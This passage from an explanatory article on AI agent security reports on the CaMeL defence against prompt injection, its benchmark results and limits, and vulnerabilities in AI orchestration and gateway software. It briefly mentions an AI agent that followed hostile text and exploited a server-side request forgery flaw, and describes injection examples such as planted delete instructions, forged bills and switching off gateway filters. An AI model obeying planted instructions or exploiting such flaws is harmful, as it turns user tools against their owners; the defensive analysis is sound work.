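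OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The fix was quick because breaking any necessary link stops an exploit chain, and ordinary patches could fix the two software flaws. The agent's general tendency to follow hostile text would have been much harder to remove in a day.

### CaMeL and permissions outside the model

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", assumes that hostile text will sometimes mislead a model, and limits the consequences. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how CaMeL combines two language models with permission checks in ordinary code.

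Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and email them to the person named at the end. A planning model, which receives only the user's request, writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and sends the email. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address. The quarantined model can't use tools or give the planning model instructions. If an attacker has added an instruction to the notes to delete files, the agent doesn't delete any, because the program has no step that does so.

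The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before the email goes out, ordinary code checks whether the recipient may read the notes. If not, the code blocks the email, however convincing the hostile sentence was.

Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with hostile text in some of the material. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several defences that filter tools or mark untrusted text, and made the agent only modestly less useful. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a competing design, reports that the agent completed far fewer tasks when CaMeL's permission checks were on, though CaMeL blocked every attack. With the checks off, some attacks succeeded.

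Both works support the claim that CaMeL is secure when its checks are on. They disagree mainly about how many useful tasks it blocks, which will depend on the permissions, the tasks and the model. Someone proposing a rival also has a reason to emphasise the lost tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that fewer tasks will be lost as models get better at writing plans. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents another rival, reports that CaMeL is significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

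Some tasks are difficult for any design of this kind. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a document, the agent has to take the account number from the document, and a forged bill will contain the attacker's number. Debenedetti and colleagues excluded a case like this from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. A user might also tell an agent to do whatever a file says, which lets the file's author control the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that attacks succeeded on such a task when CaMeL's permission checks were off.

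CaMeL also can't ensure that an answer is true. In the CV example, the quarantined model might return an undeserved high score, and no permission check would stop a recruiter from reading it. CaMeL doesn't prevent jailbreaks either, because it treats the user's request as trusted. But a mistake in its permission rules or in the code that enforces them is an ordinary fault, so a programmer can find and correct it.

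### Flaws in AI software

Guardrails and agents also run on a growing amount of ordinary software, including programs that run models, pass requests to them, or connect them to tools. Help Net Security reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026. More than 1,500 of them became public in 2026, so the monthly rate was about four times as high as in 2025. The increase may show only that there was more AI software and more people examining it.

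About half of the 2026 flaws were in *orchestration frameworks*, which developers use to connect models, tools and data into agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 782 such flaws. Some of these frameworks have components that run code, and Google's researchers warn that attackers can reach those components through prompt injection. Another 212 flaws were in software that runs models or handles requests to them. Nearly a quarter of those came from interfaces that didn't check who was connecting, or from server-side request forgery, the type of flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in Artifactory.

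Google has confirmed attacks on only a handful of the 2,076 flaws and hasn't seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure. Even ten exploited flaws would be less than half a percent of the total. Two of the exploited flaws were in Langflow, an orchestration framework, and let attackers run code or write files on the computer hosting it.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-42271, was in LiteLLM, a gateway that lets a company's applications reach many AI models through one service. It allowed command injection, which attackers could use to take over the gateway's computer and steal the keys to the company's AI accounts. Google also warns that a compromised gateway can expose the private text that employees send to AI models. If a company puts its filters and permission checks in the gateway, an attacker who takes it over may be able to switch them off without writing a jailbreak.
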